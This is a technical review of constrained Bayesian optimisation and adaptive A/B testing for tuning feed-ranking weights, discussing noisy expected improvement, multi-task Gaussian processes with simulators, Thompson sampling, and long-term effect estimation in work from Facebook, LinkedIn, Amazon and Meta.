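The method also accounts for the correlation between a candidate's value and that of the current best. Suppose two candidates have the same prediction and standard deviation, but one is a near neighbour of the current best. If the neighbour turns out better than predicted, the current best probably is too, so the improvement is smaller. The method therefore gives the less similar candidate a higher score, whereas the shortcut scores both the same.

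Letham and colleagues report that teams often prefer to choose which policy to launch by hand, using their own understanding of the trade-offs and uncertainties. For automatic tuning, they suggest choosing the tested policy with the largest value of (μ(x) − B) times its probability of feasibility, where B is a poor but feasible objective value. Choosing B still requires a judgement about risk, because B affects how much a larger gain can make up for a greater risk of breaking a limit.

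### Simulations with known answers

Researchers usually compare search methods on mathematical functions whose maximum they can calculate. They add noise, let each method choose where to evaluate the function, and measure how close it gets to the maximum.

Letham and colleagues used four such functions. One has six parameters and one constraint. The others have two parameters each, with two constraints in one case and one in the other two. Every run began with five spread-out points and continued with nine batches of five, for 50 evaluations in all. The paper repeated each run 100 times with fresh noise and compared four methods:

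- noisy expected improvement;
- expected improvement with shortcuts for the noise, using the same Gaussian processes and the same software to find the highest score;
- expected improvement as implemented in Spearmint, an existing software package;
- predictive entropy search, also from Spearmint, which picks the tests expected to reveal most about where the best feasible point lies.

Noisy expected improvement found the best feasible points on three functions and tied with predictive entropy search on the fourth. The comparison with the shortcut version is the most informative because the two methods differ only in how they handle noise. The shortcut version tended to cluster its tests around points that had good objective values but might be infeasible. On the six-parameter function, both methods eventually identified feasible points, but those from noisy expected improvement had clearly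 better objective values.

The Spearmint version performed poorly because of its cut-off for feasibility. It accepted a point as feasible only if the model gave it at least a 99% probability of meeting each constraint. With noisy constraints, often no point qualified, and the software then ignored the objective and searched only for points that were likely to be feasible.

Predictive entropy search did worse than the shortcut version on three of the four functions, although it had done well in earlier studies with little or no noise. On the six-parameter function, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.03 in an earlier study and 0.2 in this one. The earlier studies of the constrained version also updated the model after every evaluation instead of after every five. A ranking of methods may not hold at a different noise level or batch size, so choosing these matters as much as choosing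 the function.

In the simulations, Letham and colleagues gave every method the exact size of the noise, whereas a platform has to estimate it for each outcome. This made the simulations easier than live traffic, but probably only slightly, because large samples give a fairly good estimate of the noise in an average over many users.

### Two tests on Facebook's systems

The first real test tuned six parameters of the indexer in a Facebook ranking system. The indexer gathers content from various sources and decides which items to pass to the ranking model. Tuning it is therefore close to tuning a value model, but the test didn't change a value model's weights. The team wanted to raise one outcome while keeping another above a minimum.

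The first batch tested 31 policies spread across the search space. The two outcomes had a strong negative correlation (−0.78) across these policies, so policies that did well on the objective tended to do badly on the constraint. Noisy expected improvement then proposed three more policies, all near the constraint's limit. One of them was feasible by the model's estimate and had a significantly better objective than the baseline and every policy in the first batch.

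Finding a better policy in three proposals is impressive, since none of the first 31 policies was better. But the team ran the search only once and didn't test three policies from another method alongside it. An experienced engineer who had seen the first 31 results might also have found a better policy. The paper reports results only relative to the largest effect in the experiment, so readers can't tell how much the improvement was worth.

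The second test tuned seven settings of the compiler that turns Facebook's code into machine instructions, to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. After a first batch of 30 spread-out configurations, the algorithm chose 70 more, nearly all of which used less processor time than the baseline. The 70 had a median probability of 0.89 of satisfying the memory limit, compared with 0.77 for the first batch. Facebook made the best configuration the default in the open-source version of its software.

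The compiler test ran on isolated machines that replayed a sample of user traffic, so no user could react to a setting. Each experiment took several hours. These conditions made it possible to run 100 experiments with frequent updates to the model, which a team tuning a feed can rarely do. But the higher share of feasible settings would matter more on a feed, where every infeasible policy tested reaches real people.

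### Keeping the score from vanishing

Later work has improved the search without changing its basic logic. One problem arises in finding the policy with the highest score. The computer usually starts from several points and moves in the direction in which the score increases. Late in a search, however, most policies have almost no chance, under the model, of beating the best one so far. If a policy's predicted value is 40 standard deviations below f*, its score, the expected improvement, is around e⁻⁸⁰⁸, which a computer rounds to zero. The computed score is then flat around that policy, so the computer has no direction in which to move.

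Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, fix this by computing the logarithm of the score directly. With independent constraints, the product becomes a sum:

log EI(x) + Σⱼ log P(cⱼ(x) ≥ 0).

For A and B in the example, the sums are −1.02 and −0.96, so B still comes first. Taking logarithms never changes which policy has the highest score, but it makes that policy easier to find. A computer can easily handle a number such as −808.

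On a simple bowl-shaped function with ten parameters, the ordinary version stopped improving after about 75 evaluations, while the log version kept improving. Ament and colleagues also tested both versions on four engineering design problems with constraints. The log version found better feasible designs, and its advantage grew with the number of parameters and constraints. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) likewise describes flat regions as a problem that worsens as parameters are added.

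A run that tests a few dozen policies may end before the problem becomes severe, although a long list of constraints could make it severe sooner. Ament and colleagues nevertheless recommend replacing the ordinary score with the log version everywhere, since it takes little extra computation. They also found cases in which the log version didn't help, because the Gaussian process predicted poorly and the scores computed from it were therefore unreliable.

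### Searching for a whole frontier

A team that hasn't chosen its limits may prefer to see the Pareto frontier first. The search can then treat several outcomes as objectives and look for policies that extend the frontier. It measures the area between the frontier and a reference point, which is a result so poor that anything worse is ignored. With more than two outcomes, the area becomes a volume.

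Suppose the reference point is no gain in comments and a 2% fall in time spent. One tested policy raises comments by 1% and lowers time spent by 0.5%. Another raises comments by 3% and lowers time spent by 1.5%. The rectangles they form with the reference point together cover an area of 2.5. A new policy that raises comments by 2% and lowers time spent by 1% would increase the area to 3, an improvement of 0.5. A new policy dominated by either of the first two would add no area.

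The score for an untested policy is the average increase in this area under the model's predictions, which Ament and colleagues call expected hypervolume improvement. Their log version of the score did consistently better than the ordinary one on test problems with several objectives. Mapping the frontier uses some tests on trade-offs that managers would never accept. A team that already knows its limits can make better use of those tests near the policies it might launch.

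The reference point also acts partly as a limit. In the example, a policy that lowers time spent by more than 2% adds no area, however many comments it brings. Moving the reference point changes how much each part of the frontier counts, so choosing it is partly a judgment about which trade-offs matter.

### Changing fewer weights

A search can recommend changing all twenty parameters even if only five matter. A parameter with no effect may end up at the edge of its range, because policies there are far from earlier tests and the model is less certain about them. Engineers then have to review a long list of changes without knowing which ones produced the gain.

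*BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) adds a pruning step before each test. The algorithm takes the policy with the highest score and resets its parameters to their defaults one at a time, starting with the one that affects the score least. It stops when any further reset would lower the score too much. In the main experiments, pruning could lower the score by at most 20% of the difference between the policy's original score and the highest score among policies already tested.

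Suppose the best new policy scores 0.38 and the tested policies score 0. Pruning may lower the score by at most 20%, to 0.304. If returning the weight on shares to its default gives 0.375, and then doing the same for the weight on clicks gives 0.35, the algorithm makes both resets. If the remaining reset that lowers the score least would give 0.29, the algorithm stops and proposes the policy that scores 0.35. With the log version of the score, it first converts back to ordinary values, because taking 20% of a logarithm would set a different limit.

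The team tests the pruned policy, and the result informs later predictions. On functions with 50 parameters, of which two to six mattered, BONSAI came close to the best possible value while changing roughly that many. Choosing a policy took on average about 1.5 times as long as with the standard method, compared with 7 to 35 times for earlier methods that also limit the number of changes. The algorithm could miss cases where two parameters have to be reset together, but on problems small enough to check every combination, it performed about as well as the exhaustive check.

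One benchmark closely resembles the feed problem. The task is to tune ten parameters of a large web service's value model to improve two engagement outcomes, with the control group's policy as the default. BONSAI found a better frontier than PiBO, which only makes the search favour policies near the default. In each of 20 runs, both methods found sparse policies that achieved most of the best improvement.

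That benchmark, however, only simulates live traffic. Daulton and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to data from real A/B tests and used its predictions as the true outcomes. A search that also relies on Gaussian processes is therefore likely to do well on it. The benchmark also wouldn't reproduce any jumps or week-to-week changes in the real outcomes.

Changing only a few weights also depends on having a sensible default. Fewer changes make side effects easier to trace, including those on outcomes the team forgot to constrain, but don't prevent them. Changing one important weight can harm an unmeasured outcome as much as changing ten. Daulton and colleagues warn that the search may still propose undesirable policies if the objective leaves out something important, and they recommend monitoring and expert review.

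### What changes on live traffic

The average result of evaluating a known function doesn't change over time, but the effects of a new feed do. For example, a policy may do better over a holiday than in an ordinary week. A standard Gaussian process has no variable for time, so it treats such differences as noise or as effects of the parameters.

In *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared adaptive methods, which shift users towards options that look promising, with an equal split of users. They built 241 simulated settings from 78 real experiments at ASOS, an online fashion retailer, in which the effects of the options varied over days. The adaptive methods often did worse than the equal split because they followed early, temporary results. One version of Thompson sampling, which favours options with a good chance of being best, beat the equal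 split in only 51.8% of settings. Che and colleagues' own method, which plans allocations over the remaining rounds, beat it in 60.5%.

Those experiments chose among a few fixed options, so the percentages don't apply to a search through ranking weights. But Bayesian optimisation has the same weakness, since it also concentrates later tests where early results looked good. A team can reduce the risk by running each round for whole weeks, including the baseline every time, and repeating some promising policies in later rounds to see whether their effects have changed. Noisy expected improvement never proposes such repeats, because it scores any tested policy zero, so the team has to add them.

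Letham and colleagues' simulations also gave the algorithm more rounds to learn from, ten rather than the two to four that a team tuning a feed usually gets. With fewer rounds, the result depends more on the first batch and on how well the model can predict from it. Letham and Bakshy tried to get more from each round by fitting one Gaussian process to results from both live tests and a simulator.

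Even a perfect search finds only the best policy for the outcomes that the experiments measure. Feng and colleagues write that decision-makers generally want to improve long-term effects, which a short test may not capture. A researcher can calculate how far the chosen policy is from the best one on a known function, but not on live traffic, where the usual evidence of success is a gain over the baseline that persists when the team tests the policy again.

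## Tuning runs on live traffic at Facebook, LinkedIn and Amazon

Letham and Bakshy started each search at Facebook by testing 20 policies on live traffic. That was too few for a Gaussian process to learn how 10 to 20 parameters affect an outcome, so they added results from a simulator, which takes far fewer resources to run but has its own errors.

### Replaying sessions at Facebook

The simulator replays past sessions under a new policy and adds up the predicted responses. The predictions come from models the feed already uses, so the team had to build little else.

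Simulated effects tend to be too large because the simulator assumes that users look at the same number of posts under the new policy. Suppose a user looks at 100 posts under the baseline, each with a 4% chance of a comment, and a new policy raises the chance to 6%. The simulator predicts six comments instead of four, a rise of 50%. But writing comments takes time, and if the user now gets through only 80 posts, the expected number is 4.8, a rise of 20%.

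The prediction models also learned from what people did under the baseline, which helps explain why the error grows with distance from it.

The size of the error depended on which parameters the team was tuning, so dividing every simulated effect by a fixed number wouldn't correct it. The simulator also has to do more than rank policies correctly, because the team must check whether each policy stays within the limits. If the simulator shows a 2% fall in time spent and the limit is 1%, the team needs to know whether the true fall is 0.8% or 1.2%.

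### One model for live and simulated results

Letham and Bakshy's solution is a *joint Gaussian process*, which learns from the data how the simulator relates to live results. They call it a multi-task Gaussian process, with live tests as one task and simulations as another. The covariance between a result for policy x from source d and a result for policy x′ from source d′ is

Cov[f_d(x), f_d′(x′)] = B_dd′ κ(x, x′).

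The kernel κ measures how similar the two policies are, as in an ordinary Gaussian process. The matrix B describes the sources. For two sources, it holds the variance of live effects, the variance of simulated effects and the covariance between them.

Suppose live effects on comments have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and simulated effects have one of 2 points, since the simulator exaggerates. The simulator shows a 3% gain for a policy that nobody has tested live. If the simulator's own noise is negligible, the prediction for a live test depends on the correlation ρ between the two sources:

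| Information used | Predicted live gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 0 | 1.00 |
| Simulator with ρ² = 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Simulator with ρ² = 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

A 3% result from a good simulator leads to a fairly confident prediction of 1.34%, while the same result from a poor simulator hardly changes the prediction. The software estimates B along with the rest of the model, and can do so even if no policy has been tried both live and in simulation, because the kernel links each live policy to nearby simulated ones.

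The model also allows the simulator's error to vary from policy to policy, as long as it varies about as smoothly as the outcomes do. A stronger assumption is that the simulator and the live experiments share one kernel, so that a parameter with little effect in the simulator also has little effect live. This could fail for a parameter that works mainly by changing how long people stay, which the simulator does not model.

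Letham and Bakshy checked the predictions on 11 experiments, each with a different set of value-model parameters. Each experiment had 20 live policies, 100 simulated ones and nine outcomes, for a total of 99 outcomes across the 11 experiments. For each outcome, they left out each live policy in turn and predicted its result from the remaining data.

They scaled the results so that always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. For most outcomes, a model fitted to the live results alone did little better than that. The joint model made useful predictions for most outcomes and was at least as good as the live-only model on all of them. In one experiment with ten parameters, the live-only model could not be used to tell whether a policy was likely to satisfy a constraint, but the joint model predicted that outcome accurately.

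The nine outcomes in each experiment come from the same users and probably move together, so the 99 outcomes provide less evidence than 99 independent ones would. Even so, gains on nearly every outcome across 11 experiments are hard to attribute to luck.

### What a simulated result is worth

For an outcome with ρ² = 0.8, two live results and 90 simulated ones gave better predictions than 18 live results alone. For an outcome with ρ² = 0.09, the simulator helped only once there were at least five live results.

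A bound that Chai proved in 2009 explains the difference. Let ε(n) be the average squared error of an ordinary Gaussian process with n results. With n_L live and n_S simulated results, the error of the joint model is at least

ρ² ε(n_L + n_S) + (1 − ρ²) ε(n_L).

Suppose the error is 0.8 with 20 results and 0.2 with 120. Adding 100 simulated results to 20 live ones can then lower the error to 0.32 at best if ρ² is 0.8, but only to about 0.75 if ρ² is 0.09. A team can estimate ε from simulations and ρ² from earlier searches, so before running any live tests it can judge how many it needs. The bound matched the real data fairly well, except that the error fell faster than the bound predicted when there were fewer than ten live results.

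Letham and Bakshy traced this early progress to the kernel. With ten parameters, 100 simulations are enough to show which ones matter, while 20 live results are too few. When they fitted the kernel to simulated results and used only live results for everything else, the model kept much of the joint model's advantage, and nearly all of it for the outcome with ρ² = 0.09. A simulator that predicts an outcome badly can therefore still help by showing which weights to concentrate on.

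### Thirteen parameters and forty live tests

The full search alternates between the simulator and live users. After the first batch, the algorithm uses noisy expected improvement to pick 30 promising policies and runs them on the simulator. It then refits the model and chooses eight to ten of the 30 for live tests. Noisy expected improvement also favors policies with uncertain outcomes, so some of the 30 may be poor, and the simulator step removes some of those before anyone sees them in a feed. The algorithm measures improvement only against policies that have had a live test.

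In the run with 13 parameters and three constraints, none of the first 20 live policies improved on the baseline while satisfying every constraint. This isn't surprising, because if each constraint independently ruled out half of the policies, only one in eight would satisfy all three. Two further rounds brought the total to 160 simulated policies and 40 live ones. They produced feasible policies that were significantly better than the baseline, and a larger share of the live policies stayed within the constraint limits. The second round improved on the first by moving closer to those limits.

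Four other searches, with 10 to 20 parameters and three to five constraints, had similar results. Each needed 40 to 50 live tests. In all of them, most of the initial policies were infeasible, so the first batch gave many users a feed that the team would never have launched. The simulator can make this less common, because a team can explore a wide range of policies there and keep the live batch closer to the baseline.

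Letham and Bakshy call it "remarkable" that 40 live tests were enough to tune 13 parameters, and they attribute this entirely to the joint model and the simulator. They didn't run the same search on live users without the simulator, so their evidence is how poorly models fitted only to live tests predicted outcomes. Their direct comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimisation used a synthetic problem. The prediction results still make their explanation plausible, because a search can't do well with a model that barely improves on guessing the average.

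The simulator's results also drift, because it replays sessions from the hours in which it runs and different people use Facebook at different times. When the team ran the same 100 policies in two one-hour periods several days apart, the results differed, mostly by a linear shift. To correct for this, the model treats each simulator batch as a separate source. Every batch repeats some of the first policies so that the software can estimate the shift.

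### Moving users between policies at LinkedIn

LinkedIn tuned fewer weights but updated its search far more often. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, describe a feed that mixes members' posts with news, adverts and job recommendations. It ranked items by

P(viral action) + x₁ P(engagement) + x₂ P(job application).

The team wanted to maximise the fraction of feed sessions with a viral action, meaning a like, comment or share. The fraction of all sessions in which the member was active on the feed could not fall by more than 1%, and neither could the fraction in which the member applied for a recommended job.

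The search combines the objective and the constraints into one score by adding a bonus for each limit that a policy meets. The objective is a share between 0 and 1, so if each bonus is 1, a policy that meets both limits scores between 2 and 3, a policy that meets one scores between 1 and 2, and a policy that meets neither scores below 1. No number of viral actions can make up for clearly breaking a limit. The bonus changes smoothly around the limit instead of jumping, which makes the score easier to model.

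To decide which policies to try, LinkedIn used *Thompson sampling*, a method that gives each policy to users in proportion to the probability that it is the best one. The system repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far.
2. Draw many possible versions of the outcome curve from it.
3. Count how often each policy comes first.
4. Give each policy that share of the users in the next period.

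Suppose policy A has a predicted score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and policy B has a predicted score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, A scores higher in about 63% of draws, so B still gets about 37% of the users despite its lower prediction. If more data showed that B was worse, its share would shrink towards zero.

Thompson sampling can settle on the wrong policy if early results happen to favour it. *Adaptive Rate of Convergence of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization* (2017), a theoretical paper with feed ranking as its motivating example, warns that this is more likely when measurements are noisy. To reduce this risk, LinkedIn's system also tries policies at random with a small probability. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the search had begun to settle after 15 rounds, but one more random step led it to a different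 and better region, and it was stable by round 30.

LinkedIn updated the shares every hour, so 30 rounds take little more than a day. In the comparison with manual tuning, the algorithm searched for 36 hours, while engineers had taken seven days to find their best setting. Agarwal and colleagues report that the algorithm also reached better trade-offs. Engineers had to retune by hand after every significant change to the feed, so the time saving recurs.

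This result is weaker because all three outcomes are shares of sessions, and a share can rise when sessions disappear. If 20 of 100 sessions contain a viral action and ten of the others stop happening, the share rises from 20% to 22% with no additional viral actions. The two constrained shares could rise in the same way, so the loss would not violate either limit. Few people would probably stop visiting during a 36-hour search, but a search that short also can't show whether they would stop later.

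LinkedIn applied the same approach to notifications. *Rise of the Machines* (Gupta and Ouyang, 2020) describes a rule that sends a notification if the predicted chance of a click, plus a weight times the predicted chance of a visit, exceeds a threshold. The system tuned the threshold to maximise the number of sessions, with a minimum for clicks and a maximum for notifications sent. It also plotted the probability that each candidate threshold satisfied both constraints. LinkedIn's advertising and contact-suggestion teams used the software too.

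People chose the limits, setting them "to allow for a small drop", although Gupta and Ouyang describe the process as fully automatic. The software fits a separate Gaussian process to each outcome and treats the outcomes as independent. According to the presentation, this worked well, though a joint model might reduce the variance.

Both systems assign policies by member, so that a person's feed doesn't change every time they refresh. The notification system converts each member's ID to a fixed number between 0 and 1. If three policies have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, a member with the number 0.5 gets the second policy. If the shares then change to 20%, 20% and 60%, that member gets the third. Some of what the member does in the next hour may be a reaction to the earlier policy, but the system counts it as a result of the new one. Frequent updates therefore work better for outcomes that change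 right away, such as clicks on a notification, than for habits that take weeks to form.

### When the objective is too noisy to use

A later LinkedIn project had difficulty with the objective itself. Varela and Li (2020), in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*, aimed to tune a single parameter, the weight on the predicted chance of a click. Raising this weight favours content that people read without responding, such as news articles, over posts that attract likes, comments and shares, which LinkedIn calls contributions. The team wanted as many contributions as possible without reducing clicks, partly because infrequent visitors mostly read.

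The best weight for clicks changed with almost every new ranking model. A new feature might predict comments better than it predicted clicks, and even retraining the same model could change the best weight, because training is partly random. Engineers had tried a simulator but found it insufficient, so they tested several weights on live users each time.

With a for the click weight and b for the baseline's clicks per feed load, the problem was

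maximise contributions(a), subject to clicks(a) ≥ b.

The team first tested 31 weights between 0 and 0.005. Clicks rose with the weight, but the contributions data were mostly noise. The team then cut the number of weights to 15, which gave each about twice as many users, enough to lower the standard error by about 30%. It also widened the range, so that the weights differed more in their effects. A trend in contributions then became visible.

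The team next tested more weights near the apparent solution, as in the earlier search, but this made the results worse. Clicks per feed load could change by 12% from one day to the next, and the software combined results from different days as if they were comparable. A weight first tested on a day when clicks were high could look feasible when it wasn't. The team dropped this second phase and relied on weights tested over the same days.

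Contributions remained too noisy even with twice the traffic that the team had set as its limit. Varela and Li then noticed that they didn't need to measure contributions at all. Raising the click weight increased clicks and reduced contributions, so the best weight was the smallest one that kept clicks at the baseline. They replaced the original problem with

minimise the difference between clicks(a) and b.

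An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose that setting a weight to a, in convenient units, changes clicks by 6a − 3 percent and contributions by 2 − 2a percent relative to the baseline. The solution is a = 0.5, where clicks are unchanged and contributions are up 1%. Each test has a standard error of 0.3 points for clicks and 1 point for contributions. Between a = 0.4 and a = 0.6, contributions differ by only 0.4 points, far less than the difference's standard error of 1.4. Clicks differ by 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.42, which is usually enough to distinguish the two weights.

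The new tool needed 5% of traffic for two days, while a typical manual search might take 10% of traffic for four days of measurement, plus a day to switch between tests. The tool tested ten values of the weight and could choose a value between them. Varela and Li say it also set the weight more precisely.

The shortcut works only when the constraint binds. Suppose contributions change by 8a − 5a² percent instead, perhaps because some articles that attract clicks also start discussions. Contributions now peak at a = 0.8, where they are up by 3.2% and clicks are up by 1.8%. The shortcut still chooses a = 0.5, where contributions are up by 2.75% and clicks haven't changed. That policy is worse on both outcomes, and the team couldn't detect the mistake from the clicks data. A team can guard against this by occasionally running a larger test to check that contributions fall as the click weight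 rises.

Tuning two weights together is also harder, because a line of combinations keeps clicks at the baseline, where a single weight usually has only one such value. The team then has to use the objective to choose among the combinations. With several constraints, the team would also be unsure which one binds. The method therefore couldn't have replaced Facebook's search over 13 parameters, though it could set one of them once the others were fixed.

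Holding clicks constant also hides how many contributions the feed could gain for each click lost. A new model might greatly increase that number, but the team couldn't detect the change with a tool that measures only clicks. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a feed that still uses weights to combine predicted actions, including long views and contributions. LinkedIn updates the existing ranking model daily, so the balance between the actions could shift more often than anyone retunes the weights.

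### Several launch criteria at Amazon

Amazon's method compares a fixed list of options, such as different ranking models, and doesn't search a continuous range of weights. Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe its two stages in *TSMOO*. In the first, which usually lasts two weeks, an algorithm divides users among as many as 40 options and changes each option's share every day. The best few then go into an ordinary A/B test of about four weeks.

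At Amazon, an option can launch only if it is likely enough (for example, at least 66% likely) to improve every outcome. Among the options that pass, the team prefers the one with the largest gain in the primary outcome, such as revenue. An option that is certain to lower a secondary outcome by 0.1% would meet LinkedIn's 1% limit but fail Amazon's criterion.

Yet 66% is weak evidence of an improvement. It corresponds to a measured effect about 0.41 standard errors above zero. An option with no effect would reach 66% on one outcome about 34% of the time, and on both of two independent outcomes about 12% of the time.

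TSMOO extends Thompson sampling to this problem. Each day it draws a million possible sets of true effects from its model. In each draw, it discards the options that fail any criterion and records which of the rest has the highest primary outcome. If every option fails at least one criterion, it records the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. Aᵢ is the fraction of draws in which it records option i.

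Giving each option exactly this share would soon send almost everyone to the leader and leave its rivals poorly measured. TSMOO therefore assigns half of the users by a first draw and half by a second draw that must pick a different option:

share of i = ½Aᵢ + ½ Σ Aⱼ Aᵢ / (1 − Aⱼ), summing over every j other than i.

If three options come first in 60%, 30% and 10% of draws, they get about 46%, 39% and 15% of the users outside the control group. The control group keeps a fixed share of the traffic, such as 10%. The second option gets nearly as many users as the leader, which helps the algorithm tell the two apart.

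TSMOO also uses the control group to correct for the daily swings that disrupted LinkedIn's search. It subtracts the control group's result from each option's result for the same period. If a holiday raises clicks by 12% for everyone, most of that rise cancels out. Subtraction doesn't remove a *novelty effect*, in which people respond to a change only because it is new, since the control group has seen no change.

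TSMOO is meant to avoid the weaknesses of two older approaches. Thompson sampling on revenue alone does not account for the other launch criteria. Elimination methods check all the criteria but permanently drop options that do badly early on, including those that would have recovered.

Kalagarla and colleagues compared the three methods in simulations, not in live tuning runs. They took data from the first three days of a real experiment and rescaled them so that they knew which options met the criteria. Each simulation had 12 options and two revenue outcomes, and lasted 14 days. A method succeeded if at least one of its three recommendations was a correct answer. Three random picks would succeed 25% of the time with one correct answer and 62% of the time with three. The table gives success rates in percent, as ranges over the versions of the data:

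| Options that meet the criteria | TSMOO | Thompson sampling on revenue | Elimination | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, also best on the primary outcome | 58–62 | 40–48 | 61–64 | 25 |
| One, not best on the primary outcome | 47–50 | 29–37 | 48–56 | 25 |
| Three | 92–94 | 84–90 | 89–94 | 62 |
| One, with novelty effects | 27–32 | 23 | 17–25 | 25 |
| Three, with novelty effects | 64–66 | 53–58 | 49–62 | 62 |

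Without novelty effects, TSMOO clearly beat Thompson sampling on revenue alone and did about as well as elimination. Elimination was slightly better at finding a single acceptable option that wasn't the revenue leader.

With novelty effects, TSMOO had the highest success rate of the three methods, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness, but that rate was close to what random picks would achieve. The simulated effects were harsh, since every good option looked worse than usual for three days and every other option looked better. Under those conditions, two weeks of data from up to tens of millions of daily visits might barely help a team choose what to validate.

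When no option met the criteria in a simulation, the paper counted the one with the highest primary outcome as correct. If that option did very badly on the secondary outcome, revenue-only sampling succeeded in 48–54% of runs and TSMOO in 26–27%. This is weak evidence against TSMOO, because the team couldn't have launched the "correct" option anyway.

The paper also reports that in five past experiments at Amazon, 28 days of data had the statistical strength of only 10 to 14 independent days. This is probably because the same people return, so later days add less new information than the first. A longer test may therefore reduce noise less than a team expects, although the team may still need one to let novelty wear off.

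### AI agents that propose the next policy

A Gaussian process uses only the results of tests in the current search, while engineers also remember earlier projects. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, tried to give a language model a similar memory at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Their agent searches a library of past experiments, sorted by product area, ranking stage and objective, and proposes a change with specific parameter values. Human reviewers can block a proposal that would endanger the system but don't edit it. After each live test, the agent compares the result with related tests, then adjusts the parameters or tries a different mechanism.

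The agent scores each tested policy by adding up the gains in the main outcomes and subtracting a penalty for every guardrail metric that fell. It first multiplies each change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which prevents a lucky gain from counting in full but also shrinks uncertain losses. If live-stream sales fell by 1.2% and the confidence weight were 0.5, the agent would count a fall of only 0.6%. A cautious team might want the opposite for guardrails, with more uncertainty leading to a larger penalty.

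The agent's live run lasted eight days and had five rounds, each on 10% of traffic with an equally large control group. Its final policy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% (confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Human experts had reached a gain of 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%) after ten rounds over 14 days. The agent finished sooner because it needed fewer rounds, although each round took slightly longer.

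The intervals overlap too much to show that the agent's policy was better. If they are 95% intervals from independent tests, the difference of 2.15 points has an interval from about −1.6 to 5.9. All four guardrail metrics rose, but their intervals all include zero, and the one for live-stream sales extends down to −0.4%. The final policy ran for only two days and raised orders by 1.1%, compared with 2.3% for the experts' policy. The run shows that an agent can reach a clear gain in sales within a few live rounds. But Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with Bayesian optimisation, so it is unclear whether the agent's memory of past experiments is more useful than a good statistical search.

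### Unnamed outcomes, selected runs and short tests

Most of these reports don't give enough information to judge whether a team made a good trade-off. Letham and Bakshy don't say which outcome each Facebook search maximised or which ones it constrained, and Varela and Li leave out the click and contribution rates. A statistically significant gain on an unnamed objective might matter a great deal or hardly at all. Without the size of the changes in the other outcomes, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of one outcome the team gave up to improve another. Jiang and colleagues' report is more useful because they name the outcomes and give confidence intervals even where these weaken their case.

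Companies also choose which runs to describe. Letham and Bakshy call their 13-parameter search typical of "a collection of successful optimizations", and they say the team would normally stop a search if its model predicted poorly. Their five examples show that a search can work under real constraints, but knowing how often it does would require a count of every search the team started, including those it abandoned. LinkedIn's comparisons with manual tuning have a similar gap, since a company has little reason to publish a case in which its engineers did better.

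The live results also cover short periods. LinkedIn's searches lasted 36 hours and two days, the last policy at Kuaishou ran for two days, and Facebook's tests ran for several days each. Over such a period, a feed that provokes more comments looks better even if some commenters will tire of it by the following month.

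## Long-running experiments and short-term stand-ins

The effect of a ranking change can grow, fade or change sign after a short test ends. In one Meta test, the best policy on the first day was no longer the best a week later. Feng and colleagues report that the effects had levelled off by then.

Novelty is one reason for such drift. Another is learning, since people may need weeks to notice that a feed has become more useful or more tiresome. A third is that less active users enter the test later. Suppose a policy raises comments by 2% among daily visitors and lowers them by 2% among everyone else. If daily visitors write 80% of the comments in the test on day one and 50% after two weeks, the measured effect falls from 1.2% to zero, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

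Drift can also start late. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes a 20-week test of a hot-topics panel on the search page of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The test covered 3.6 million users. The effect on how many days a week people searched showed no downward trend for seven weeks, then declined steadily. WeChat decided not to launch the panel.

For ranking changes, the best available figure comes from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a test will show these fractions of it:

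| Day of the test | 7 | 14 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the final effect | 15% | 28% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

A policy that will eventually reduce daily users by 1% then shows a loss of 0.28% on day 14. That is within a limit of 0.5%, which the loss would reach only after a month.

### Short tests beside a long one

Running every test for longer would reduce this problem, but four rounds of two weeks already take eight weeks. Feng and colleagues' "fast and slow" design fits the rounds into the time of one long test:

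1. Test a set of policies, spread across the allowed range, for about two weeks.
2. At the same time, test other policies on separate users for a few days.
3. Fit a joint Gaussian process to all the results so far and predict the long-run effects of untested policies.
4. Replace the short test with a new one, using policies that look promising in the long run, and repeat until the long test ends.

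Meta commonly runs four rounds this way. It reassigns users to arms for each short test, so that any lingering effects of an earlier policy spread evenly over the arms. This adds some noise but doesn't favour any policy.

The joint model has the same form as the one Letham and Bakshy used to combine live tests with a simulator, except that short tests replace the simulator. The long test shows how early results differ from later ones. In a one-parameter illustration by Feng and colleagues, the short-term outcome is best when the parameter is about 0.15, and the long-term outcome is best when it is about 0.6. The model finds the long-term optimum even though none of the policies in the short tests has a long-term result.

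The policies the search favours have had only short tests, so their long-run effects are predictions. In a faster version of the design, Meta runs a final long test on the best of them. A two-week final test would bring the total to four weeks, half the time of four long rounds.

Feng and colleagues report a saving of over 60%, which they describe in one passage as elapsed time and in another as experimental resources (traffic multiplied by days). They also say that the framework has produced an average of more than 30 major launches a year. One project, on retrieval systems, saved over two megawatts of computing capacity. These numbers show that teams at Meta find the design useful, but not whether it finds better policies than a slower search would, because Feng and colleagues don't report a live comparison between the two.

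Their comparison used four simulated problems. Two were based on Instagram's value model and had seven and ten parameters. Each search lasted 20 simulated days and could test between 24 and 48 policies. The fast and slow design found clearly better long-term policies than a standard search that used only two-day tests.

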